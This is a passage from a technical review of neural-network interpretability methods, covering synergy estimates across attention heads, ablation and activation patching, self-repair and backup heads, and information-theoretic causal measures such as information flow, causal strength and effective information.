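Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, appears to contradict both studies. He recorded which positions each head attended to most on 500 maths questions, and tested groups of three heads for joint effects in GPT-2, TinyLlama and the older BERT. He found every group redundant.

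But the estimates had reached the limit set by the sample size. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer had an estimated mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of questions. Nearly every question had produced its own pattern of attention in each head, which makes any three heads look perfectly redundant, even unrelated ones. The result is therefore not evidence against synergy.

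Bouchaffra's pruning experiment illustrates a better design for ablation. He removed the lowest-scoring heads within each layer of GPT-2, so the choice didn't favour any part of the model. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing them at random raised it to about 38.0. His score doesn't measure synergy, but the same procedure would work with one that does.

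Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "synergy heads" in a different sense in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*. They studied models that process both images and text, masking the image, the text or both and observing how each head's output changed. Their synergy heads are those that depend on both kinds of input without strongly favouring either. They note that their synergy term can be negative and is not a true measure of synergy, and they classify heads mainly by the separate contributions of image and text.

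### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic core as a leading example in their argument that claims of "emergence" cannot be compared, or even properly disputed, without a common criterion. Researchers often call a capability emergent when a system seems to be more than the sum of its parts, but some mean interactions between heads and others mean a team of AI agents that outperforms its members. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

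Their best argument is that simpler measures combine things analysts need to separate. Two components can have high mutual information with an outcome because they duplicate each other or because they complement each other, but only in the first case can one replace the other when it fails. Their predictions are also testable. For instance, they expect a model trained to reason in writing to show less synergy within each forward pass than an ordinary model, because it can spread the integration over many tokens.

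Critics could object that simpler measures are enough, or that the framework groups together systems with very different mechanisms. Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures are useful and present decomposition partly as a vocabulary for interpreting them. That position is easier to defend than the claim that decomposition offers a precise criterion, because the result depends on how redundancy is defined, and they concede that no definition is best for every purpose. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), for example, starts instead from a definition of unique information that Nils Bertschinger and others proposed in 2014.

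The choice of redundancy measure can determine whether a system passes a test for synergy. One of Riedl and Rosas's tests is whether two components have positive synergy about their joint next state. With minimum mutual information, the two unrelated coins in the table pass with 0.53 bits, because knowing both coins predicts their joint next state better than knowing either one.

Following Riedl and Rosas's own guidelines would reveal this error. They recommend subtracting the value measured on surrogate data in which each series keeps its persistence but loses its relation to the other, which would reduce the coins' excess synergy to about zero. They also recommend using a second definition of redundancy and testing the method on examples with known answers, including one where minimum mutual information and Bertschinger's definition give different results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues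 report none of these checks. Riedl and Rosas nevertheless call the core causally necessary for capabilities that require integration, which is a stronger claim than ablations without layer-matched controls can support.

The study also doesn't meet their main criterion, which requires information about an outcome relevant to the task, such as whether the answer is correct. The target of its decomposition is instead the heads' own output lengths at the next token. The ablations do measure such outcomes, but they remove heads in large groups, so they don't show whether any two heads have a joint effect.

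An analyst can test two heads directly by ablating each alone and then both together. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For one pair of heads in the first layer, the separate ablations reduced the model's score by a total of 2.24, but the joint ablation reduced it by only 0.73. The paper interprets this as redundancy. However, if the heads were exact duplicates that could replace each other, ablating either alone would do little damage and ablating both would do much more. Here, at least one of the separate ablations did more damage than the joint one, which suggests that each head's effect depends on the other's presence.

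## How do interventions trace influence, and where do they mislead?

Ablating two heads separately and then together is one of several ways to measure influence by comparing runs of a network that differ by a deliberate change. These methods vary in what replaces the original activation and in how far the change can spread.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This much-studied task is called indirect object identification. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The usual measure for this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which typically makes the right name about 35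 times as probable as the wrong one.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer logit difference to probability as a measure. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. But an increase of 2 in a logit could raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

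### Ablation

Let $m$ be the logit difference and $z'$ the value that replaces a component's activation $Z$. The effect of an ablation on prompt $x$ is

$$m(x) - m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')\big)$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this the total effect of the component, because the change can spread through everything downstream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, calls the result of the same experiment an indirect effect, because it treats the component as a link between the input and the output.

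The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced outputs with their averages instead. This method, mean ablation, removes only the information that varies across the averaged prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

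Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. A single replacement gives a noisy result, so McGrath and colleagues repeated each ablation with 15 prompts.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one relevant respect. For the sentence above (the clean prompt), a suitable corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as two prompts and three forward passes. The first two passes record the activations on each prompt. The third repeats one prompt with a single activation copied from the other, and the analyst measures how much the logit difference changes.

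The direction of copying determines what the intervention tests. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the original activation was necessary for the right answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If a component needs both inputs, like an AND gate, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. If either input is enough, as in an OR gate, restoring one repairs the component, but corrupting only one has no effect.

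Denoising a late component can also restore the whole behaviour, because its activation already includes the results of the earlier components that feed it. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the component produces the behaviour on its own.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by all routes. To isolate the effect of one head on another, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching:

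1. Run the original sentence and one with three random names, and store the activations of both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the source head's activation from the second sentence, while holding all other heads at their original values. Record what the receiving head would now take in.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only that input to the receiving head, and let everything after it respond normally.

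The change in the logit difference measures the source's effect through this one connection. The effect is "direct" in that no other head lies between the source and the receiver, though the neuron blocks can still respond.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They then found four earlier heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. These four are a real case of the selection problem described earlier. Because the names in the sentences are random, pairwise mutual information with the copied name could miss the effect of these heads, but path patching detects it.

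The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head mean-ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

### Gradient approximations

Activation patching needs a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching replaces those passes with a straight-line estimate, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write as

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\cdot(z'-z)$$

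Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients, give this estimate for all components at once. The estimate is accurate if the score changes in proportion to the activation, but with attention it often doesn't. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ on the first. At $s=5$ the weight is 0.993. A patch that moves $s$ to −5 lowers the weight by 0.987, but the gradient at $s=5$ predicts a fall of only 0.066. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two values of $s$, predicts a fall of 0.986 with ten points.

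Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used ten backward passes for integrated gradients and compared it with RelP, which needs one. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current prompt. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". They scored a circuit $C$ by running the model $M$ with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated:

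$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues measured both results on the original model, so the evidence doesn't depend on the approximation that selected the neurons.

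RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it misses a component's effect on where the model attends. Anthropic's attribution graphs, diagrams of how features contribute to one another on a single prompt, had the same gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The original graph showed an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but not why any head attended to that word.

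Their extension uses the fact that an attention score, before it is converted to a weight, is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In this example, the relevant heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When the team suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names in those heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". The method explains each score separately, but a position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions, so a full explanation also has to cover why the head gave those positions little weight.

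### Testing a proposed algorithm

The methods so far find components that matter, while interchange interventions test a specific claim about what a component represents. The analyst makes the same change in a simple algorithm and in the network, then checks whether the outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind this approach.

For the example task, the algorithm might find whether the first or the second name is repeated and output the other one. Suppose the analyst thinks certain heads store the position of the repeated name, which is second in "Mary and John … John" and first in "Alice and Bob … Alice". If the algorithm processes the first sentence but takes the position from the second, it outputs "John". Copying the heads' activations from the second sentence into the model's run on the first should therefore make the model answer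 "John", a name that the second sentence does not contain. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Tests that pair sentences with the same position are easy to pass, since the algorithm predicts no change.

Wang and colleagues ran a related test on the early heads that detect repeated names. When they copied in activations from sentences with a different position, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the four heads that steer attention. When they changed the names but kept the position, the figure was less than 8%. Both results support the idea that these early heads pass on a position.

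### How the methods compare

In this table, $N$ is the number of prompts or prompt pairs, $C$ the number of components and $E$ the number of connections.

| Method | Held fixed | Source of the values | What a zero means | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Nothing | Recorded inputs | The components are independent on these inputs | $N$ |
| Conditional transfer entropy | Nothing, but the analysis conditions on other components | Recorded inputs | The source adds nothing to what the others reveal | $N$ |
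| Ablation | The prompt | Zero, an average or other prompts | Replacing this component alone doesn't change the score | $N(C+1)$ |
| Activation patching | The prompt | One chosen prompt | Copying this activation alone doesn't change the score | $N(C+2)$ |
| Path patching | The prompt and all other routes between two heads | One chosen prompt | This connection alone doesn't change the score | About $N(E+C+2)$ |
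| Attribution patching | The prompt | One chosen prompt | The straight-line estimate is zero | $2N$, plus $N$ backward |
| Interchange intervention | The prompt | One chosen prompt | An accuracy of zero means the algorithm is always wrong | $2N$ per hypothesis |

### Duplicates and joint effects

The word "alone" in the table matters because ablating one component at a time can miss duplicates. Suppose a network outputs $\max(A,B)$ and $A=B=1$. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Conditional mutual information also misses such duplicates, as the earlier examples showed. Denoising finds them because, if both are 0 in the corrupted run, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. A different replacement value would also help, since raising $A$ to 2 changes the output.

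Testing components in groups solves this in principle, but GPT-2 small has about $10^{19}$ possible sets of 14 heads, too many to try one by one. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead give each component a mixing coefficient that blends its original activation with its activation on a second prompt. They then adjust all the coefficients together by gradient descent, with a growing penalty that pushes most of them to zero and the rest to one.

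They looked for the heads that most affect gender bias. With 40% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, their joint search scored 0.233 in 1.6 minutes on one dataset. Choosing the heads with the largest individual effects scored 0.205 in 2.8 minutes, and repeatedly adding the best remaining head scored 0.237 but took about six hours. In Llama-3.2 1B, the joint search had a much larger advantage on a second dataset, scoring 2.747 against 0.415 for the heads with the largest individual effects. The joint search can also do worse, because gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best set. When choosing 10% of the Llama model's heads on the first dataset, it scored 0.366 against 0.450.

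Even a circuit that performs well can omit components. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the whole model, searching for sets of heads whose removal made the two behave differently. For the worst set they found, the circuit's logit difference and the model's were 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

### Self-repair

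Besides the problem of duplicates, later components in a language model often respond to an ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads supplied the name instead. They identified eight of these "backup" heads and suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They named it the Hydra effect. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation would therefore make a layer that contributes 1 to the logit appear to contribute 0.3. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from neuron blocks that normally lower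 the leading token's logit and now lowered it less.

Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that in an intact network, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect with and without the main heads present, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the name task, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by single ablations. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen because removing them did similar damage, so the method does not simply pick out heads that react to any damage. However, the analyst must already know which heads are the main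 ones.

Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along, opposing the main component, and that ablation only releases this opposition. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and changed the main component's signal gradually. At a dose $\lambda = 1$ it has its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda=0$ the midpoint. Between 1 and −1, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

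$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main component. A negative $\gamma$ means the later component opposes the main signal even in the intact model. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses to two other doses fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch.

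The dose scale also shows why ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda=-2$ on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement it gives $\lambda=2$, which doubles the signal instead of removing it.

Ahmad and colleagues chose most of their directions for their links to words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, seven of ten heads in the name task followed the same law. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results. As its experiments removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, which fits the idea of released opposition. Backup heads also contributed more, but cutting only the direct path from the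 removed heads to the backups did not reproduce this increase, so the backups must respond at least partly through other components.

Self-repair also affects experiments on attention. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads to change its answer about Aunt Sally. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads.

An ablation correctly measures the effect of removing a component, but it is a poor measure of what that component contributed in the intact network.

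### Activations that never occur

An intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many methods and can be harmless or misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds.

If a neuron outputs 10 on French text and 0 on English, its average on an equal mixture is 5, a value it never takes. Replacing its output with that average may affect the next layer in a way that is irrelevant to both languages. Resampling avoids this by using a value the neuron does take, but that value can still be abnormal in combination with the values of other neurons. If $A$ and $B$ are equal on every prompt, a later neuron that computes $|A-B|$ always outputs 0. Patching only $A$ to a different value activates that neuron, so the analyst finds an influence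 that never occurs when the network runs normally.

### The choice of second prompt

Mueller and colleagues warn that the replacement value strongly affects which components appear influential. Patching can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Changing "Mary and John … John" to "Mary and John … Mary" changes both the correct answer and its position. Changing it to "John and Mary … Mary" changes the correct answer but leaves it in first position. Changing the final name to "Bob" removes the repetition, which tests whether the model detects repetition at all. If Wang and colleagues had changed only the names, they might have concluded that the repetition-detecting heads were irrelevant.

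A patch that damages the model can also improve the logit difference. In a corrupted run where the right answer is "John", the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is about −3.56. A patch that breaks the model so that both names become equally likely raises this difference to zero and appears to restore half of the clean behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two names separately.

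### Directions through dormant pathways

Analysts also patch single directions in the activations instead of whole components. This can create an effect where the component has none. Suppose a component outputs the vector $(u,w)$, where $u$ equals the input, which is 1 or −1, and $w$ is always 0. Later layers don't use $u$, but they would respond if $w$ changed. Copying the whole vector from one input to another has no effect on the output, because only $u$ changes.

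Now suppose the analyst patches only the diagonal direction, in which $u$ and $w$ rise together. The clean vector is $(1,0)$ and the vector on the other input is $(-1,0)$. Replacing the clean vector's diagonal part with the other's gives

$$(1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The second number is now −1, and the output changes in line with the other input. The patch has moved information from a number that does not affect the output into a pathway that is normally inactive. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect could easily choose this one. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole vector reveals the problem here, because a direction should not usually have a much larger effect than the activation that contains it.

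## Can information measures be computed from interventions?

Ablation and patching intervene on the network, but they usually measure only how much one score changes. Mutual information covers every kind of change and has a fixed unit, the bit. Several researchers have tried to get both advantages by keeping the formulas of information theory but replacing observed probabilities with those that result from setting a variable.

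*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that in a network without added noise, the analyst has to supply those probabilities by sampling the inputs, the interventions or both. The proposals below differ mainly in their method for choosing the values to set.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, a preprint that appeared in a journal in 2008, compare their approach to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. To measure the flow from $X$ to $Y$ while holding a third variable $Z$ fixed, they define

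$$I(X\to Y \mid \mathrm{do}(Z)) = \sum_{z} p(z)\sum_{x} p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z))\sum_{y} p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x,z))\,\log_2\frac{p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x,z))}{\sum_{x'}p(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(z))\,p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x',z))}$$

Information flow is conditional mutual information with each "given" replaced by "set to". If $Y$ copies a fair coin $X$, the flow is 1 bit from $X$ to $Y$ and zero from $Y$ to $X$. If $Y$ is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins $X$ and $Z$, the flow from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit when $Z$ is held fixed and zero when $Z$ is left random.

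An example from Ay and Polani compares two systems that can produce identical recordings. In the first, two binary series copy each other's last value. In the second, each series inverts its own last value. If the series start with opposite values, both systems alternate between (0,1) and (1,0), so no measure computed from observations alone can distinguish them. The information flow between the series, with the target's last value held fixed, is 1 bit in the first system and zero in the second.

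The result depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Ay and Polani's formula for this example fixes the target's entire past. Because the source copies the target, this would also fix the source after the first step, and the flow would be zero in both systems.

*Directed Information* (2026) shows that for two interacting series, the average gap between conditioning on one series and setting it by intervention equals the information that flows back to it from the other. In a forward pass, no information flows from later layers to earlier ones, so any such gap between layers must come from shared sources.

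### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues intervene on a connection instead of a variable. They cut the connection from $X$ to $Y$ and feed $Y$ an independent random value with the same distribution as $X$. The causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the altered system, or the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from the first with a code designed for the second. If $Z$ stands for the other inputs to $Y$, this is

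$$C_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y \mid x',z)}$$

With recorded data, the analyst can intervene on a connection by shuffling the source's values among the samples and recomputing the target. This is like giving out a vaccine at random, regardless of who asked for it, while keeping the total number of doses the same. In a neural network, it amounts to resample ablation of a single connection.

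The measure is 1 bit when the output copies a fair coin, and 1 bit for each input when the output is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins. It is also 1 bit for each input when both inputs to the exclusive-or are copies of the same coin. The exclusive-or then always outputs 0, so every observational measure is zero, but cutting either connection would make the output random.

Information flow can give a different answer in this last case. Suppose $X$ is a copy of $Z$ with a 10% error rate, and $Y$ is their exclusive-or. Setting $Z$ largely determines $X$, so the flow from $X$ to $Y$ with $Z$ held fixed is only 0.469 bits. If $Z$ is instead the noisy copy of $X$, the recordings are the same but the flow is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues object that the strength of a connection into $Y$ shouldn't depend on which of its inputs influences the other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019)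 argues that neither measure answers a clearly stated causal question.

Causal strength can also be infinite. If a continuous target is fully determined by its inputs, cutting any connection that affects it usually gives an infinite divergence. The measure stays finite if the target is the next token, since the model gives every token a positive probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers widely use KL divergence to compare a model's outputs before and after an intervention. Averaging that divergence over many replacement values gives an upper bound on causal strength, which instead compares the original output with the average of the altered outputs.

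### Effective information

Effective information, which Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced in 2003, ignores the values that occur in use. The analyst sets every unit in a layer $L_1$ to independent random values with maximum entropy, written $H^{\max}$, and measures the mutual information with the next layer:

$$EI = I(L_1;L_2)\ \big|\ \mathrm{do}(L_1=H^{\max})$$

The maximum-entropy distribution for a two-state unit is a fair coin flip. A copy gate and an exclusive-or gate then both have an effective information of 1 bit. The table below compares the measures in bits. The first three numeric columns are for the connection from $X$, and the last is for both inputs together.

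| Gate and inputs in use | Conditional mutual information | Information flow, other input held fixed | Causal strength | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies $X$; other input is an unrelated coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies $X$; both inputs are copies of a third coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies $X$, which is 1 in 99% of cases; other input is an unrelated coin | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
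| Exclusive-or of independent coins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or; both inputs are copies of a third coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or; $X$ is a copy of the other input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Information transfer and causal effect

Janzing and colleagues propose axioms for causal strength and show that their measure satisfies them. If $X$ is the only influence on $Y$, the strength of that influence should equal the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$. The strength should depend only on how $Y$ responds to its inputs and on the joint distribution of those inputs. It should be at least as large as the conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given $Y$'s other inputs. Removing connections with zero strength should leave a causal diagram that still fits the data, and if a set of connections has zero strength, so should each connection in it. Transfer entropy violates the first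 two axioms when two series copy each other, because it is zero where the axioms require 1 bit.

In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008 preprint of a 2010 article), Lizier and Prokopenko argue that transfer entropy measures how much the source helps an observer predict the target, not the source's effect on it. Information flow measures how much changing the source would change the target. They consider both measures worth knowing.

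Transfer entropy and information flow, which is computed from interventions, give different results on rule 54, a cellular automaton in which each two-state cell updates from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The pattern has a repeating background crossed by moving shapes called gliders, which researchers have long regarded as the automaton's way of sending signals. In the background, the transfer entropy from a cell's neighbours is close to zero because the cell's own past almost completely predicts its next state. Information flow is about as strong there as in the gliders, because changing a neighbour would change the cell. Of the two measures, only transfer entropy distinguishes the gliders from the background.

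For the influence of a cell's left neighbour, the averages were:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, 16 past values | 0.080 |
| The same, also conditioning on the other neighbour | 0.193 |
| The same, with one past value | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

With a single past value, conditional transfer entropy nearly matched the causal measure. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend it as a substitute when intervention is impossible, provided the analyst conditions on the right sources. They also found positive transfer entropy from a cell two places away, which cannot affect the target in one step. They therefore advise finding the causes by intervention first, then using transfer entropy to study what those causes contribute.

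The two positions are compatible. Janzing and colleagues accept that the right measure may depend on its purpose, and they don't claim that measures violating their axioms are inappropriate. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) likewise treats the two quantities as related but not equivalent. In a trained network, transfer entropy might show where new information arrives on typical inputs, but only if the variables conditioned on don't already determine the target.

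However, intervening doesn't solve the problem of joint effects. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure, like transfer entropy, fails to separate the effect of one source from the effect of several together. The exclusive-or of two independent coins supports this conjecture. If we measure the information flow from each input while holding the other fixed, the two flows add up to 2 bits, as the conditional transfer entropies did. Causal strength has the same fault when each connection is measured separately, but measuring both together gives the correct total of 1 bit.

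Comparing single and joint values helps but doesn't identify the mechanism. In the earlier example of two Gaussian inputs added to noise, the causal strength is 0.5 bits for each input and 0.79 bits for both, so addition also gives a joint value below the sum of the single values. With duplicate inputs, the joint value is above the sum. If the target takes the majority value of three copies of a fair coin, cutting one connection gives zero, cutting two gives 0.42 bits and cutting all three gives 1 bit.

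### Effective information during training

In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information in two small trained networks. One classified irises by species from four measurements, using layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other classified the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, using layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To calculate effective information, they set one layer at a time to 10 million random states, divided each neuron's range into equal bins, and computed the mutual information between that layer and the next.

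Effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the network began to overfit. In many hidden and output layers it first rose, as individual connections transmitted more, and later fell, as the effects of different connections overlapped. It changed little in layers that the task didn't need.

These results show that the measure responds to training, but they are weak evidence that it explains learning. Weights generally change most when the error is falling fastest, so almost any quantity computed from the weights would change then too. The team trained three networks per task and compared the curves by eye.

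Marrow and colleagues argue that binning avoids infinite information, but it also makes the estimate depend on the bins, as it does for recorded activations. In the paper's preprint, the estimates converged within 10 million samples in tests with eight bins per neuron and layers of up to six neurons. With eight bins each, the 25 inputs of the MNIST network would have about $4\times10^{22}$ possible states. Nearly every sample would be unique, so the estimate would reduce to the entropy of the next layer's binned output. The estimate could level off as samples were added and still be too high.

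The preprint also measures joint effects by subtracting the mutual information of all pairs of neurons from the effective information of the layer. An exclusive-or scores 1 bit and a copy gate scores zero, but two output neurons that copy the same input score −1 bit. The MNIST networks scored higher than the Iris networks. The preprint interprets this as more joint processing, but less duplication among the output neurons would also raise the score.

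### Later work

Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021), in *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, adapted the method to decide which neurons to remove from a network without using its training data. They fed Gaussian noise into the first layer only and let it pass through the network, then removed the neurons that shared the least information with their inputs. Across 24 small networks trained on two sets of colour images, this raised the error slightly less than competing methods did. The method did poorly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they attributed to the images being mostly zeros and so unlike Gaussian noise. It also did worse on deeper networks.

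As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of effective information between the layers of a transformer. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which presents a theory of how causes operate at different scales, mentions AI interpretability as a possible application but doesn't apply the theory to it. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it calculates its measure from recorded activations, which it assumes to be Gaussian, rather than from interventions.

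Zhang and colleagues ran the closest experiment on large models, in which they injected noise into layers that also included the middle and late ones. They predicted that the middle layers would be the most fragile, but this was true of only three of their eight models, all Qwen. They measured the effects by changes in the generated text, so the results are not in bits.

Related work measures how much of a variable's influence originates with that variable. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) separates this part from what the variable inherits from its own causes. Inside a network without noise, every component inherits everything from the input, so its own contribution would be zero. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the idea to explain a trained network's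 output by the causes behind its inputs rather than by its internal parts.

### Random activations and real ones

Effective information describes a network in states that may never occur in use. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the criticism that there is no empirical reason to prefer a uniform distribution over any other. The choice of distribution can matter a lot. In the table above, the gate whose input is almost always 1 transmits 0.08 bits in use but has 1 bit of effective information.

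Marrow and colleagues reply that this is the purpose of the measure. Randomising a variable is the standard way to establish causation, and any information that the next layer shares with injected noise must have come from the noise. The result describes the mechanism and doesn't depend on a particular dataset, which they consider an advantage for studying generalisation, since that concerns inputs the network hasn't seen. *A Law of Emergence* (2025), which applies maximum-entropy interventions to physical systems, defends them as the least biased probe but warns that results from a badly chosen probe may reflect the probe more than the system.

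The defence works for a two-state gate, which has only one maximum-entropy distribution. For continuous activations, the analyst must also choose a range or a variance. Suppose a neuron switches on when its input exceeds 1, and the analyst draws the input uniformly from zero up to some limit. The neuron's on-off state carries 1 bit about the input if the limit is 2, 0.47 bits if it is 10, and 0.08 bits if it is 100. ReLU activations have no natural upper limit, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine the result.

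The argument from generalisation is also weaker for hidden layers than for the input. New inputs still pass through the earlier layers, which restrict the states a hidden layer can reach. If two hidden neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, no input can make them differ, but independent noise added to each makes them differ almost every time. Injecting noise only at the input, as Ferianc and colleagues did, avoids these impossible states, though their MNIST results suggest that unrealistic inputs still cause problems.

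Effective information also doesn't measure the most that a mechanism could transmit. An AND gate with uniformly random inputs gives 0.81 bits, but choosing the inputs so that it outputs 1 half the time gives a full bit. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this maximum, the potential influence, from the factual influence, which is measured on the inputs that actually occur. Effective information doesn't measure factual influence either, because it uses uniformly random inputs.

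*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) notes that maximum-entropy interventions can be impractical in large systems and describes an alternative that makes only local changes around the system's current state. Causal strength is another compromise. It draws each replacement from values the source actually takes, but the combination with other activations can still be abnormal.

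Nihat Ay's *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* later proposed a measure that needs no abnormal states. It uses the recorded distribution but treats two values of a source as the same if the target responds to them identically, whatever its other inputs are. When a gate copies one of two duplicate inputs, the measure assigns the full bit to the copied input and zero to the other. But a neuron with a nonzero weight on a source can usually respond differently to each of the source's values. The measure then reduces to ordinary mutual information, including any that comes from the source's correlation with the neuron's other inputs.

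## Do observational measures predict what interventions find?

An observational measure is useful if it ranks components roughly as interventions would, even if it doesn't capture causal strength. Few studies have both computed such a measure and intervened on the same network. Two of them, described earlier, gave mixed results. In one, ablating synergistic attention heads did more damage than ablating random ones, but the comparison didn't control for layer. In the other, most of the links inferred using transfer entropy in evolved artificial brains were false.

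### Following a message

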